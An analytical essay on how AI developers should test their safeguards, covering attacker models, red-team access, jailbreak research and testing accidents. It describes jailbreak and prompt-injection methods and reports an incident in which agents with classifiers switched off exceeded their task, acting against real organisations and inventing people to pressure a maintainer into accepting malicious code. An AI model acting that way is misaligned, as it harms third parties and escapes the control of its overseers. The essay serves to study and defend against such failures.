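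Frequent retraining looks more promising, though it probably offers less protection than changing a secret key. The imaginary developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case retrains its classifiers every 24 hours. Each retrained classifier probably resembles the previous one, whereas a new key is unrelated to the old one. Retraining should block the jailbreaks the developer has found, but one that only an attacker knows about could keep working for months.

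Kerckhoffs faced a similar argument from experts who thought an army's cipher only had to hold for three or four hours, because orders go out of date quickly and the army could change the key. He agreed that changing keys was essential but called it a deceptive advantage, which an army couldn't count on through a long campaign. He added that some messages matter for longer than a day, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. Instructions for a weapon stay useful for much longer than that, and retraining the classifier doesn't take them back from anyone who already has them.

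A developer could also use randomness, for example to choose which of several classifiers checks a request. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a legitimate secret, since an attacker can know how the system makes the choice without knowing the result. But attackers can try again. If a request gets through one time in ten, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success, unless the developer bans the account first. Athalye and colleagues let the image defences keep their random choices secret and still broke the defences that relied on randomness.

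Researchers have tried to build a proper key into image classifiers. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) proposes a detector with settings that the defender can change after an attack. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) puts a secret key inside a public design, but concedes that the key may be hard to keep secret. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), the defender uses a key to transform each image before the classifier sees it. The paper assumes that attackers never see the model's outputs under the correct key. The developer of a public chatbot can't assume that, because users have to see the outputs.

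Identity checks fit Kerckhoffs's principle much better, because an attacker who learns that a developer asks for a passport still doesn't have somebody else's passport. But the checks only control who gets access, so they don't help against a verified user who turns out to be dangerous.

### What the principle justifies telling testers

Secrecy does help, and this is the best objection to assuming that attackers know the defence. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which applies Kerckhoffs's principle to AI, notes that attackers may have a harder time if they first have to work out how a system is built. Shannon said only that the enemy finds out in the long run, and a company might replace its safeguards before then. But Kerckhoffs made an exception to his principle for a few people writing to each other briefly, and a popular AI system has millions of users. New safeguards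 may also keep much of the old design. A developer that uses only uninformed testers can't tell how much protection would remain after a leak.

I think the principle is convincing for written descriptions of the safeguards and for policy text.

Employees, contractors and outside testers all have to read them, and the developer can't rewrite them overnight, so they resemble the codebook. But the system produces classifier scores and a monitor's reasoning anew for each request, so someone who steals yesterday's scores still can't see how tomorrow's attempt will score. For that, an attacker would need continuing access to the developer's servers, or a leak like the one Bleichenbacher found, where a reply revealed more than its designers realised. Developers should therefore check whether their error messages and response times reveal which layer blocked a request.

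The principle doesn't justify loosening a threshold or switching off a layer at all, since learning how a safeguard works doesn't weaken it.

OpenAI remarked that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for real attackers to reach. That is a good point about failures that depended on the testers reading the monitor's chain of thought or being exempt from bans. But Kerckhoffs's principle implies that OpenAI should fix the failures that depended on the internal policy guidance as if that guidance were already public.

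## The case for matching testers to realistic attackers

Carlini and colleagues want researchers to test a defence against someone who knows everything about it. Other security researchers begin by asking who would attack. They think a safeguard can be judged adequate only against a specified attacker, such as the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, so testers should have roughly that attacker's skill, access, money and time.

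Stronger testers would find more flaws, but some of those flaws might endanger nobody. Suppose testers who can read a monitor's chain of thought find a jailbreak that an outsider would need ten years to discover. The developer might spend a month repairing it while novices copy a cruder jailbreak from a forum. The developer might also make its classifiers stricter to pass the test, and so block more harmless requests. After enough alarming results like this, it might stop taking them seriously.

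### Rules that fit no real attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticised the study of adversarial examples in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. More than fifty papers on defences had used much the same rules: the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly, and the defence succeeds if the model still labels the image correctly. Many of the papers described this as a security problem, but Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a convincing example of a real product whose attackers would have to make changes too small to notice.

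One popular example of an attack was to alter a stop sign slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. The car's designers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them over.

Under these rules, researchers often assumed that attackers knew everything about the model, which outsiders rarely do, but didn't let them make large, obvious changes to the input, which outsiders make all the time. For example, people who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture to get past automated detection, and their viewers don't mind.

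An experiment by Gilmer and colleagues shows how misleading such rules can be. They tested the best defence available for a model that reads handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it under the usual rules, but it failed completely when they changed the background of each image and left the digit readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle was also an effective attack. In the median case they needed only six queries to make the model err, and they didn't use its weights or training data.

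Researchers who followed the usual rules had also built several defences that made the model less accurate on ordinary images. An attacker who submitted ordinary images until the model got one wrong would have fooled the defended model more easily than the original.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, would settle such trade-offs by estimating how often attackers are present. In one comparison, a defended image model was better than an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. Far fewer than 7.1% of a chatbot's users want to build weapons, but a single success could do so much harm that strict safeguards are still worthwhile. To decide how many harmless requests to block, a developer needs to estimate both how common such users are and how much harm one could do.

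*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt and Ahmed, 2024) argues that overly generous assumptions about attackers have also held back new defences. Researchers commonly let the attacker bypass any defence that isn't built into the model, so a new defence has to be part of the model and almost perfect to pass. But companies use models as small components of larger systems. A developer would make the same mistake if it tested a chatbot's refusals with both classifiers switched off and concluded that the whole system had failed.

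### How real attackers behave

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues studied what attackers do in practice. A security company let them examine records from its system for detecting phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. For the 40 sites that phishers targeted most, the system was unsure about 9,174 pages in July 2022. Two of the researchers went through about half of these pages, until they had 100 that looked like attempts to fool the system. The phishers had blurred or cropped logos, changed the style of a company's name, or left the name out. None of this requires calculating gradients, and phishers have used some of these tricks for decades.

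The sample includes only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would miss any attack good enough to make the detector confidently wrong. It's also hard to tell whether an attacker calculated a change or made a lucky guess. In the slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

Phishers also use simple tricks because they work. If the company trained its detector to handle blurred logos, some phishers would give up and others would look for something better, so the way people attack a weak defence is a poor guide to how they would attack a strong one.

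Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that defenders should estimate what an attack would cost the attacker and what the attacker would gain, then how much damage it would do, before deciding whether a countermeasure is worth its cost. Researchers often skip this. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 27% didn't mention economics.

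Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are common. Carlini and colleagues' stricter rule is for researchers who want to know whether the idea behind a new defence is sound, which is best tested against a fully informed attacker. A company that can make only one repair this month wants to know which repair would stop more of the people attacking it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may assume attackers have perfect knowledge, but they don't think companies should set their priorities that way.

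Two papers support matching testers to realistic attackers, with some reservations. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that researchers often assume attackers have information that they usually can't get. But it found that all six of the most studied types of attack apply to AI systems in use, so generous assumptions are sometimes correct. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, think that many attacks don't justify the cost of a more robust model, because they are unlikely or because a company can stop them better without machine learning. They also identify cases that require a robust model.

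### Realistic access to a chatbot

Facebook's defence against spam shows how much an attacker's access matters. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at the company, spammers have to get past four layers. These layers check whether a program is posting automatically, whether the account is fake or stolen, whether the account behaves like a spammer's, and finally what the post contains. When Facebook blocks spammers, they usually can't tell which layer caught them, and two identical posts can get different responses.

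Testers who saw each layer's verdict would skip this guesswork, so the time they took wouldn't show how long a spammer would need.

Wang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, want tests of language models to be similarly realistic. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025), they argue that a test should give an attacker with an ordinary account only a limited number of requests, because in practice the developer can ban the account or fix the flaw. An attacker who has the model's weights should be allowed to retrain it, because a little retraining is usually enough to break its safeguards. A test that provides the weights but prohibits retraining matches almost no real attackers.

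Even supporters of realistic tests accept that giving testers an advantage over real attackers can be useful for finding flaws to repair. Testers with full access might help a developer make a model more robust, although users will never see its weights.

Realism can also make a test harder to pass. Wang and colleagues want testers to hold long conversations with chatbots, because models that resist a single hostile message often give way over several. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) clearly describes a much weaker attacker, who sends one prompt, sees the response and doesn't know how the safeguards work. The benchmark sends each harmful request with and without a jailbreak to measure how much difference the jailbreak makes. But anybody can send a chatbot a second message, so a developer who relied on this benchmark alone would be preparing for an attacker with fewer options than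 an ordinary persistent user.

Matching an attacker's effort is harder than matching their access. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 competition in which contestants had to disguise ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would miss them. Contestants could see the detectors' scores. Four teams succeeded with every page on every detector:

| Final place | Queries sent to the detectors | What the competition's records show about effort |
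|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two scientists, who finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | No figure for people or hours |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Automated queries, probably with little human work |

The winners sent the fewest queries but were the last to finish. They had waited to see how the other teams did, so their 42 days overstates how much they worked, but they also relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work. A limit of 500 queries would have stopped the person in third place, who may have spent the least time of the three teams that didn't rely on automation. Developers who want to match testers to an attacker therefore have to choose limits for several kinds of effort, and each choice favours a different kind of attacker.

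Computing power is easier to measure than expertise. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares jailbreak strategies when attackers use equal amounts of computing. That would help a developer estimate what an automated attacker could do with $1,000 of computing, but it would be less useful for predicting what two patient specialists could do with almost none.

Success rates can also mislead. Wang and colleagues give the example of a red team that tries one brilliant jailbreak, succeeds, and reports that the model failed 100% of the time. If the team also tries 99 jailbreaks that don't work, the rate drops to 1%, but the model is just as vulnerable.

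### What the US draft guidelines ask for

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, combines matching with compensation. It recommends that developers list the attackers who might misuse a model, the steps those attackers would have to take, and how the model could help with each step. One capability may need several entries because different attackers, such as a criminal organisation and a foreign government, might use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways.

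When a red team tests the safeguards, the developer should compare the team's expertise, resources and time with those of "a relevant threat actor". If the team falls short, the institute suggests giving it more resources or access, or an easier task, "to compensate for any remaining gaps between the red team and threat actors". This reasoning would not justify giving an advantage to a team that already matches the attacker.

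The institute's draft, however, sets only a minimum for what testers are told. Testers should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and the developer should state what the testers don't know about the safeguards. A developer could therefore tell testers everything and still follow the draft.

The draft doesn't specify which attacker a developer must prepare for. So one developer could choose a lone novice and another a well-funded group, and both could say they had tested against a relevant threat actor.

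The institute is less strict about gaps in effort when evaluators test a model's capabilities, asking only that they account for those gaps when interpreting the results. Shah and colleagues go further, arguing that exceeding an attacker's effort in these tests is probably too conservative. Yet they want to give red teams extra advantages when testing safeguards, which looks inconsistent.

The harm from mistakes doesn't explain the difference. DeepMind adds safeguards only if it finds dangerous capabilities, so if a capability test misses one, DeepMind may release the model with no safeguards against it. That seems at least as bad as missing a jailbreak.

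Developers have an advantage over most attackers in capability tests. Their evaluators can retrain the model and face no safeguards, so even ordinary effort may exceed what most attackers could manage. In a safeguard test, however, the red team has to find a flaw that the people who built the safeguards missed, and many attackers will be searching for it too after launch.

If this is the reason, it supports giving advantages only to red teams that are behind real attackers. Clymer and colleagues' contractors may be ahead of a lone novice but behind all the people who might share what they find, so the developer has to decide whether to treat the attacker as one person or as that whole group.

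### A precedent from nuclear security

US nuclear regulators describe the attackers a site must be able to stop, then stage mock attacks based on that description. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial power plants, calls this description the design basis threat. (The Department of Energy sets its own for nuclear weapons sites.) The commission's public rules describe well-trained attackers who are willing to die and may have help from an insider, who might only pass on information or might disable alarms and join the attack. The commission keeps more precise details secret, such as the number of attackers. A 2005 law requires it to stage mock attacks at each plant at least once every three years.

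A realistic attacker can get secret information from an insider. If an AI developer thinks an attacker could bribe an employee, its testers need the internal policy text just to match that attacker.

The design basis threat also has an upper limit. The commission doesn't require plants to defend against attack by an enemy state, since that is the government's job. An AI developer could set a similar limit and say openly that its safeguards aren't meant to stop, for example, a foreign intelligence service. People could then debate whether the limit was acceptable, which is harder if the developer never names an attacker.

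Matching testers to realistic attackers requires somebody to choose the attacker, and those who pay for the defence have an interest in a weak one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to strengthen its design basis threat, which describes the attackers that nuclear plants must be able to defend against. Its staff proposed that plants prepare for certain weapons, then removed some of them after the nuclear industry objected. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised this in 2006. Officials told the auditors that they had changed the list because of further analysis of intelligence. The auditors replied that the process made the commission appear to have considered what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against, rather than the threat itself.

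Unlike the nuclear industry, which had to persuade a regulator, an AI company that writes its own description of the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone, and it can launch sooner if the attacker it describes is weak.

### If the developer gets the attacker wrong

Even an honest developer could easily simulate attackers inaccurately. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists the difficulty of imitating attackers among the main challenges in managing misuse. A company may lack an attacker's time, infrastructure or unusual expertise, and some realistic tests would be too dangerous or unethical to run.

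Attackers also become more capable after launch, as published jailbreaks reach people who couldn't have found them on their own. To match a novice, the developer would have to give testers every tool that others will publish while the system is online, including tools that don't exist yet. The institute asks developers to consider what ways around their safeguards might become public, and how quickly they could respond. Considering this is sensible, but it makes the realistic attacker much stronger than "novice" suggests.

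The most common attacker may not be the most dangerous. A company that detects phishing can concentrate on common tricks because it can afford to let a few pages through. Rare attackers matter more for weapons that could kill thousands of people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 novices each have a one-in-a-million chance of building such a weapon with an AI system's help, while ten trained biologists each have a one-in-a-thousand chance. Each group then has about a 1% chance of at least one success, so a red team matched to the novices would miss half the risk. But some of the biologists might succeed without AI, and safeguards on an AI system can't prevent that.

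Developers can reduce the temptation to underestimate attackers by letting outsiders make some of the decisions. The institute recommends red teams that are independent of the developer and have no conflicting incentives. But an independent team can't correct a badly chosen attacker if the developer has already fixed the team's budget, deadline and access, so outsiders would need a say in those too.

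The draft also suggests a method that depends less on anyone's description of the attacker. The developer finds the lowest level of access, from an ordinary account to a copy of the model's weights, at which the red team reaches its goal. It could do the same with skill, money and time. If a graduate student with an ordinary account and $500 gets dangerous help within a week, the safeguards have failed against almost any attacker worth considering, and nobody needs to argue about which one is realistic. If only experts who can see classifier scores succeed, and only after two months, the developer has to explain why no real attacker could do the same, and others can judge whether the explanation is believable.

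## The case for withholding details and keeping safeguards on during tests

A developer who shows testers its classifier scores or internal rules has to trust them to keep that information secret. If it also loosens a safeguard, it has to make sure that nothing harmful gets out during the test. A cautious developer could avoid both problems by giving testers an ordinary account and leaving every safeguard on. But the two problems need different remedies, and a developer can have good reason to worry about only one of them.

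### How much secrecy slows attackers

People who work on security have two opposing slogans, "no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire asks when disclosure helps. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), Swire describes an open-source camp and a military camp that disagree about disclosure because they start from different assumptions.

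Swire's model rates the factors that affect how useful it is to hide information as high or low, without giving them numbers. One factor is how much an attacker learns from each attack. If attackers learn a lot from every attempt, they will soon know what the defender was trying to hide. Secrecy helps a great deal in surveillance, presumably because someone who doesn't know about a wiretap learns nothing about it by making another call.

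Some parts of an AI safeguard are much easier to learn about than others. A user who sends a few hundred requests and notes the refusals can work out roughly what the rules forbid, so hiding the policy text may not delay attackers for long. But the same user could send requests for a year without seeing any of the monitor's reasoning. Details also stay secret longer if the developer bans people who keep probing, and for less time if those people share what they learn.

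Swire saw no necessary difference between computer security and physical security. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, objected on a mailing list that people know whether someone stole their chair today but may not know whether someone hacked them. AI developers have the same problem. They can log jailbreaks that fail, but one that gets past every safeguard may look like an ordinary conversation, so a developer could keep relying on a secret that attackers worked out months ago.

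### Anderson's symmetry

Ross Anderson concluded in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under certain ideal assumptions, publishing a program's code helps attackers and defenders equally.

Testers find the easiest bugs first. Anderson shows that if a system has many bugs and its makers fix each one they find, then after a long period of testing, new bugs turn up at a rate of roughly K/t, where t is the hours of testing so far and K depends on how good the system was at the start. After ten times as much testing, bugs turn up a tenth as often.

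Now suppose the testers can't see the code, and this makes every bug λ times harder to find. In t hours, they remove only as many bugs as they would have in t/λ hours with the code. An attacker who had the code would then find bugs at a rate of λK/t. But if the attacker can't see the code either, they work λ times more slowly, and the rate is K/t again.

The same argument applies to inside information about an AI safeguard. Suppose, with invented figures, that K is 1, the red team tests for 1,000 hours, and inside information makes anyone who has it ten times faster.

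| Who has the inside information | Flaws that attackers find per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Testers only | 1 |
| Nobody | 10 |
| Testers and attackers | 10 |
| Attackers only | 100 |

Under Anderson's symmetry, attackers find 10 flaws whether everybody has the information or nobody does. But a company that runs an AI system on its own servers can give the information to its testers alone, and then attackers find only one flaw.

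If one of those testers leaks everything, attackers find 10, which is no worse than if the developer had told nobody. The worst result comes when testers work without the information and attackers get it some other way, for example from an employee. On these assumptions, a developer gains nothing by withholding the information from its testers.

The assumptions favor informed testers, though. Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, recalls the consternation his theorem caused when people took it as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. His original paper lists several ways the symmetry between the two breaks down in the real world.

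For AI safeguards, the most important reason to withhold details is that a system may have too many bugs to fix. Anderson gives the extreme example of a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. Because there are so many, an attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find only about 1,000 bugs, so attackers can find one almost as easily as before. If inside information made testers ten times faster, they would find about 10,000, or 1%, which would still barely slow attackers down. But if the information leaked, attackers would need 100 hours instead of 1,000. A developer in this position should share inside information with as few people as possible.

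The case for withholding details is therefore much stronger if a safeguard has an enormous number of flaws than if the developer can repair most of them. UK AISI broke the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, which looks more like the first situation. A developer could check by recording how long its testers take to find each new jailbreak. Informed testing is making the system safer if those times increase as repairs accumulate, but if they don't, the testers are mostly adding to a list of attacks that somebody could steal.

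The developer also has to make repairs quickly. Anderson reports that IBM used to fix a bug in its mainframe software the eighth time someone reported it. When his own team gave another company nine months to deal with a flaw before publication, the company's departments spent all nine months arguing about which of them was to blame.

### Hiding the layers from users

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study by FAR.AI with researchers from UK AISI, provides the best AI-specific evidence for hiding information. The team built a system with an input filter, a model trained to refuse and an output filter, then tried to break it.

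STACK, an attack designed for layered defences, succeeded 71% of the time on a set of questions about catastrophic weapons on which existing attacks had never succeeded. In that test, the attacker could see which layer had stopped each failed attempt. When researchers developed the attack on one system and used it against another that did not reveal this, it succeeded 33% of the time.

Hiding the verdicts may therefore have cut the success rate by more than half, but it's hard to be sure, because the attacker in the second test also faced a system it hadn't practised on. A third of the attempts still worked. The researchers' system also differed from commercial ones in ways that could have skewed the results in either direction. Its models were probably much smaller, but the researchers allowed its filters a false positive rate of 15%, which would be far too high for a real product.

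McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to make every refusal look the same and take the same time, so that users can't tell which layer blocked them. They also advise keeping the models used as filters strictly separate from any model available to the public. This takes very little effort, and most developers should probably do it.

However, the advice is about what users see. McKenzie and colleagues also want developers to test their systems against attackers who understand how the layers fit together. A developer can follow both recommendations by hiding the verdicts from users and showing them to its red team.

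### What testers could leak

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) examines how outside evaluators could become a security risk. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote it for RUSI, a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

They rate how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. Access to evaluation data, which includes test results and the developer's descriptions of likely attackers, gets a high rating for accidental exposure. It gets a medium rating for jailbreaks, because the results reveal known weaknesses and defences. The ability to send requests and read the answers, which every user has, gets a high rating for jailbreaks.

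A list of working jailbreaks is probably the most useful thing an attacker could steal from a red team. Testers who succeed produce such a list even if they know nothing about the safeguards and attack the deployed configuration. So withholding a developer's documents from testers protects those documents, but the developer still has to protect the test results.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and admit that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their closest example of a leak through outsiders is LLaMA, a language model that Meta gave to approved researchers in February 2023. Somebody then published the full model, including its weights, on a file-sharing network. None of their examples involves a red team giving away how a safeguard works. They also left out government evaluators such as UK AISI, so their ratings don't directly cover the testers who have received the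 most inside information. Google paid for the work and has an interest in limiting outsiders' access, but their report argues against blanket restrictions.

Telling a tester a secret adds less to the risk of a leak when more people already know it. Suppose that each person who has read the policy text has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. If 200 employees have read it, the chance of a leak is about 87%, and telling five testers adds less than one percentage point. If only five employees have read it, telling five testers almost doubles the chance, from 4.9% to 9.6%. The risk of leaks is therefore a stronger reason to withhold details that few people inside the company know than to withhold documents that half the staff use every day.

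### Arrangements for confidential access

UK AISI's own principles say a developer needn't share every commercially sensitive detail of a safeguard with everyone involved. The developer can also publish a redacted version of its argument that the safeguards are sufficient. It can therefore show its policy text to the red team but withhold it from a second firm that reviews the evidence.

*A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a follow-up to Swire's article, however, separates commercial reasons for withholding details from security reasons. A company may want to hide how it trains a classifier because a competitor would copy the method, even if an attacker could do nothing with it. A confidentiality agreement can deal with that problem, since a competitor has to worry about lawsuits. Someone planning a biological attack doesn't, so the developer needs to control who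 sees details that would help an attacker and what those people can take away.

Hurel and colleagues suggest that developers could vet testers, give each of them only what the task requires, and make their credentials expire automatically. Developers could also log what testers do and require them to destroy the data afterwards. For the most sensitive material, they could use an enclave, a protected computing environment where testers can work with the material but can't copy it out. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) proposes that national authorities certify or accredit evaluators, which would spare each company from deciding for itself whom to trust.

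Suppose a developer hires twelve testers. The developer could give all twelve a short description of the layers, which an attacker could mostly work out anyway. After a background check, three of them could also read the policy text in an enclave and see classifier scores through an interface that closes on the last day of the test. If one of the three later turns dishonest, that person can describe the rules from memory but can't score new attempts. The other nine would also show how far people get without the extra help.

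Such controls take time and money, and they don't make leaks impossible. A tester with a good memory can remember the main idea of a document after leaving an enclave. But the developer's employees can do the same, and the developer has already accepted that risk.

### Accidents with the safeguards off

A test can also do harm while it is running, even if nobody leaks anything. This happened in July 2026, when UK AISI was testing AI agents, systems that work on a task by themselves over many steps. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute gave the agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, let them use the open internet, and switched off their cyber classifiers.

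The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the task they had permission to do and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The 21% rate is a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere, partly because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used.

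In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and stopped everything within about an hour of the first alert. But that alert came from general security monitoring, about three days after the behaviour began, and the institute says that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent from succeeding.

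A second accident involved Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026), Irregular was also using OpenAI models with reduced safeguards. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup error in the test environment gave them access. The target's made-up name happened to match a real website's, so a model broke into that website. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data.

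One reply is that containment failed in both cases, and that weakening the safeguards was harmless in itself. UK AISI's list of causes partly supports this. It includes the open internet access, the lack of live monitoring, the agents' persistence and the failure to tell them what they couldn't do online. UK AISI adds that a faulty task description led some of the agents to conclude wrongly that the challenge had no permitted solution. The missing classifiers aren't on the list, although the institute accepts elsewhere that its choice of configuration partly enabled what happened.

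UK AISI tested without the classifiers, so nobody can tell from these runs whether the classifiers would have stopped the agents. But a system with both classifiers and containment can still prevent an accident if either one fails. Once a tester switches off the classifiers, a single mistake in a network setting may cause an accident, as Irregular discovered. Evaluators who weaken safeguards should therefore treat containment as their only remaining protection and check it before each test.

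UK AISI is adding finer controls on internet access, as well as monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. It says evaluators should assume a capable model may try to exceed its task, and should limit in advance how far it could get. OpenAI has promised to review how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

Evaluators can also test models without internet access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic measured such behaviour in simulation, where Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in about 30%. Anthropic cautions that the results don't predict how the models behave in the real world. Sealed tests therefore lose some realism, but they don't harm anyone outside the test.

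Both accidents happened in capability tests. Many safeguard tests are much less dangerous, because they involve a person asking a chatbot for forbidden information. If a loosened threshold lets a harmful answer through, the answer appears on the tester's screen, and the developer mainly has to make sure nobody copies the transcript. But testers who loosen the safeguards on an agent that can act online face the same danger as UK AISI did.

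Weakening safeguards only partly can reduce the danger. A loosened threshold still blocks the highest-scoring requests, which are often the ones a developer most wants to stop. A layer that no longer blocks anything can still score requests and alert a person when one looks bad enough, so testers can get past it without anyone turning it off. With this kind of monitoring, UK AISI might have noticed its agents' behaviour on the first day.

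### When a developer withholds the whole model

In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Ticong, citing the *Financial Times*, writes that the decision worried people in the institute and the British government. Anthropic had previously let government researchers test systems at several stages of development and used their findings to improve its defences.

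Anthropic gave no direct reason for leaving out the UK. It has said that only selected American organisations can use Mythos 5.1 for now, because the model can do sensitive cybersecurity and biology research that somebody could misuse, and that it is working to widen access. But Mythos 5 had the same restriction, and UK AISI still got to test it. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after the July incident, which came between the two models. The incident could explain why the UK was left out, but nothing Anthropic or the institute has said confirms this.

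The general public gets the same underlying model under the name Claude Fable 5.1, with more safeguards. Access to Mythos 5.1 would therefore give Fable 5.1's testers much the same advantage as turning off some of the safeguards. Anthropic's stated concern about misuse is a reason to be careful about who gets that advantage, but a weak reason to refuse a government institute that has already handled the previous version, unless Anthropic doubts that the institute can contain the new one. In that case, Anthropic could have offered a test on its own servers without internet access. UK AISI may still get to test Mythos 5.1 later, but it will have missed the chance to find flaws that Anthropic could fix before launch.

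## How much knowledge of the safeguards helps testers

Developers that share the details of their safeguards with testers and developers that hide them both assume that the details would save someone trying to break the safeguards a lot of work. If that assumption is wrong, neither sharing nor secrecy achieves much. Informed testers have broken many safeguards, but people without inside information have often broken them too, so the informed testers' successes alone don't show how much the information helped.

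### What government testers received and found

The main record of informed testing comes from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic worked with UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

UK AISI attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards from May until August, with the inside information and the exemption from bans described earlier. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI kept strengthening the safeguards between rounds. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI fixed parts of the product, changed how it enforced its policies, and retrained its classifiers. Testing the whole product was especially useful because it exposed ways for harmful content to get in or out without any safeguard checking it.

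By the end of testing, UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks that beat the full set of safeguards, but only by using sophisticated techniques and triggering many flags. Those flags would probably have gotten an ordinary attacker's account banned before the attacker found a working jailbreak.

CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and learned how the system was built before attacking the released version. It found two flaws and combined them with another attack to take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI tested whether outsiders could harm a user, so the result provides little evidence about safeguards against misuse.

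Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company lists what else they received:

- models with every level of protection, from none to the full set
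- details of the safeguards' architecture, internal reports and known weaknesses
- the content rules, including specific forbidden requests and the criteria for judging answers
- classifier scores as the testers worked

The testers found several universal jailbreaks. One led Anthropic to redesign the safeguards' architecture, because blocking that attack alone would not have stopped similar ones. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

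Anthropic says the documents helped testers concentrate on promising areas, and the scores helped them refine their attacks. The range of models let them develop an attack against an unprotected model and then work up to the stronger defences. OpenAI makes the weaker claim that access made testing more efficient. UK AISI calls the access necessary for the work, which is clearly true of prototypes, since nobody outside the company can attack an unreleased safeguard without access.

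All of this is plausible, but nobody had a similar team attack the same safeguards without the documents. The testers were also specialists who had months to work and could talk to the people who built the system. Both companies and both institutes have reasons to describe the arrangement as a success.

Earlier tests of Anthropic's classifiers don't show how much knowledge of the safeguards helps testers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that extensive human red teaming of a prototype produced no universal jailbreak. UK AISI counts more than 3,700 hours of human testing, with one fully successful attack. The government teams found several, but they attacked different versions and were probably more skilled than the average tester.

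Flaws that informed testers find can stay useful long after the test. OpenAI says in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (2026) that it checks the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and also runs new automated attacks. But an outside test is not necessarily an informed one. Under OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessors by default get information and models that the company intends for the public or for use in its products, and they get more only when an evaluation requires it. A developer that reports that a jailbreak took six hours should also report what the testers knew, because that figure is much less reassuring if they had classifier scores than if they didn't.

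### What repeated attempts achieve

Academic studies have more controlled comparisons, although most change several things at once. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or email to make an AI agent act against its user.

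The defences' inventors had mostly tested them against fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against one defence, MetaSecAlign, a fixed attack succeeded 2% of the time and an adaptive one 96%.

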